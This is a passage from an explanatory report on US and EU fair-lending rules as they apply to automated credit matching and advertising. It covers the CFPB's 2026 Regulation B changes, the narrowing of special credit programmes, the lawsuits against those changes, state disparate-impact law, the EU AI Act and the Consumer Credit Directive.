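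This leaves very little that applies to credit matching. When Meta's software showed the credit union's advertisement mostly to men in the earlier example, the women who weren't shown it saw no statement that could discourage them. A woman using a comparison site may see a list with an expensive loan at the top, but nothing in it would make her think that a lender would refuse her because she is a woman.

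When commenters raised digital advertising, the bureau accepted that targeting technology may bring new risks but said the "knows or should know" standard deals with them. This answer is unconvincing because the standard applies only to statements. Elsewhere in the rule, the bureau acknowledges that lenders may leave some groups out of advertising campaigns and that some people may not learn of every available lender.

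The CFPB justifies the change partly on grounds of access. Lenders had complained that ordinary decisions on branches and outreach carried legal risk, and the bureau argues that they can now promote loans to underserved groups without fear of being found to have discouraged everyone else. This helps the credit union to a limited extent. It could mail an offer to women farmers with less risk under this part of the regulation, but it still couldn't target them on Meta, whose rules forbid it. The bureau also deleted a comment that had expressly allowed lenders to seek out disadvantaged groups. It called the comment unnecessary, though credit unions and others had asked to keep it because it gave them legal certainty.

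A smaller edit affects audits directly. The law protects the results of a lender's voluntary self-tests from use in court, but the new text no longer lists prospective applicants among the people who can't obtain them. The bureau calls this a technical correction, but state attorneys general warned that lenders would be less willing to test how they treat people before an application if the results could be used against them.

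If the two groups in the opening table were Black and White borrowers and every stage ran on neutral software, the gap between 7.5% and 14.4% would probably not violate Regulation B. Deliberate exclusion would be different, because the CFPB says the rule doesn't permit redlining, and older civil rights statutes also ban intentional discrimination.

### Special credit programmes

The 2026 rule also narrows the exception that lets lenders favour disadvantaged groups through special purpose credit programmes. Since July 2026, for-profit lenders can't use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. For other protected traits, such as age, they must show that each participant would have been refused credit because of that trait. For-profit programmes can therefore no longer offer better terms to people who would have got a loan anyway. The rules for government and nonprofit programmes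 haven't changed.

In June the CFPB also withdrew its guidance on setting up such programmes, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). The bureau called it "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

The effect on total lending will be small because the programmes were small. In 2023 the government-sponsored mortgage companies bought about 15,000 loans made through the programmes, 0.8% of all the loans they bought. Opponents answered that the companies bought about 57,000 of these loans between 2022 and 2024 and paid about $82 million in subsidies, which mattered to the people who received them. The CFPB suggests that lenders may offer the money to other borrowers instead, but concedes that any benefit from this is probably small too.

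The change also affects the lower cut-off for lower-income areas that Meursault and colleagues suggested testing through these programmes. A lender that chose the areas by income wouldn't be using a protected trait, so under the new text it may not need a special programme. If it chose them for their racial make-up, the area would be an intentional proxy for race and the scheme would be illegal. Because income and race overlap heavily across US neighbourhoods, a lender would need good records of why it chose the areas it did.

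### Lawsuits and state law

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC, in May 2026 to overturn the rule. It is challenging the bureau's reading of the Act, its cost-benefit analysis, the 32-day comment period and the acting director's authority. The alliance didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds.

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit on October 29, challenging all three changes in federal court in Massachusetts, according to their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the legal battle as ongoing, so the rule was still in dispute more than three months after it took effect.

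States can go further than federal law. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law may still treat a disparate impact as illegal. In May 2026 Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair-housing law.

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending, among other things. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) summarizes the complaint. The association claims that the rule lets challengers rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, doesn't require them to show that a gap is large or statistically significant, and can leave the lender to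 prove that no less discriminatory method existed. It argues that the safest way to comply would be to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids.

The choice of whose figures to use is central to any whole-chain audit. A lender's own applicant figures leave out everyone its advertising or reputation kept away, so only outside figures can reveal those losses. But outside figures also include people who didn't want a loan or couldn't have repaid one, and a lender has some reason to object to being held responsible for them. The auditor in the opening table avoided this problem by assuming that all 2,000 people wanted a loan, which a real auditor would first have to establish.

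No judge had ruled when Romero wrote, a day after the filing. The association also complains about the cost of following separate rules for New Jersey. That cost will grow if more states act while the federal government withdraws.

### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. Lenders must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using such a system, and anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU later amended the act to delay them until December 2, 2027.

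The Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or require a lender to adopt the fairer of two models. It does let developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. European auditors may therefore have a clearer legal basis than American ones for testing with real data on race, if they can get people to provide it.

The category covers scores for people, so a model that scores companies falls outside it. Software that chooses who sees a loan advertisement, or ranks offers by expected clicks, probably falls outside it too. A comparison site that predicts whether lenders would approve a particular user is a harder case, because that prediction comes close to judging the user's creditworthiness.

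The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, covers most personal loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" deals. Lenders and intermediaries must tell people when software has used their personal data to tailor an offer to them. If software has assessed someone for a loan, that person can ask for a human review and an explanation, and lenders can't use data from social networks in the assessment. None of these rules requires lenders or intermediaries to tell borrowers which offers the software left out. The directive protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover a loan for a farm or a shop.

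### Rural borrowers and small loans

The US lists of protected traits include neither rural residence nor loan size. The opening table's ratio of 0.52 between rural and urban borrowers would not by itself violate federal credit law, even if a comparison site hid every loan under $1,000 or a lender refused every farm more than 50 miles from a branch. This was also true before 2026.

The old effects test gave small borrowers some indirect protection. Black-owned firms tend to be smaller and ask for smaller loans, so a high minimum loan size could harm them disproportionately, and a lender might have had to justify it. If the lender had lowered the minimum, small borrowers of any race would have benefited. The CFPB describes a similar effect in rural areas, where lending often relies on informal knowledge of the borrower. Without disparate-impact liability, lenders may put less effort into identifying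 neutral policies that shut some rural people out. The bureau also expects other rural borrowers to see more advertisements and have more choice, and it calls the overall effect ambiguous.

The EU directive comes closer, because it bans discrimination based on "place of residence" in the conditions for getting a loan. But the ban protects people legally resident in the EU, and its main purpose is to stop lenders from turning away customers from other member states. It may not help a villager against a lender that prefers city borrowers in the same country.

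Since these groups have no legal protection of their own, lenders are also mostly free to favour them. A bank can set a lower fee for rural borrowers or reserve places for small loans at the top of a list without a special credit programme, provided it isn't using location or loan size as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. It can measure the result without guessing who belongs to each group, since every application includes the address and the amount.
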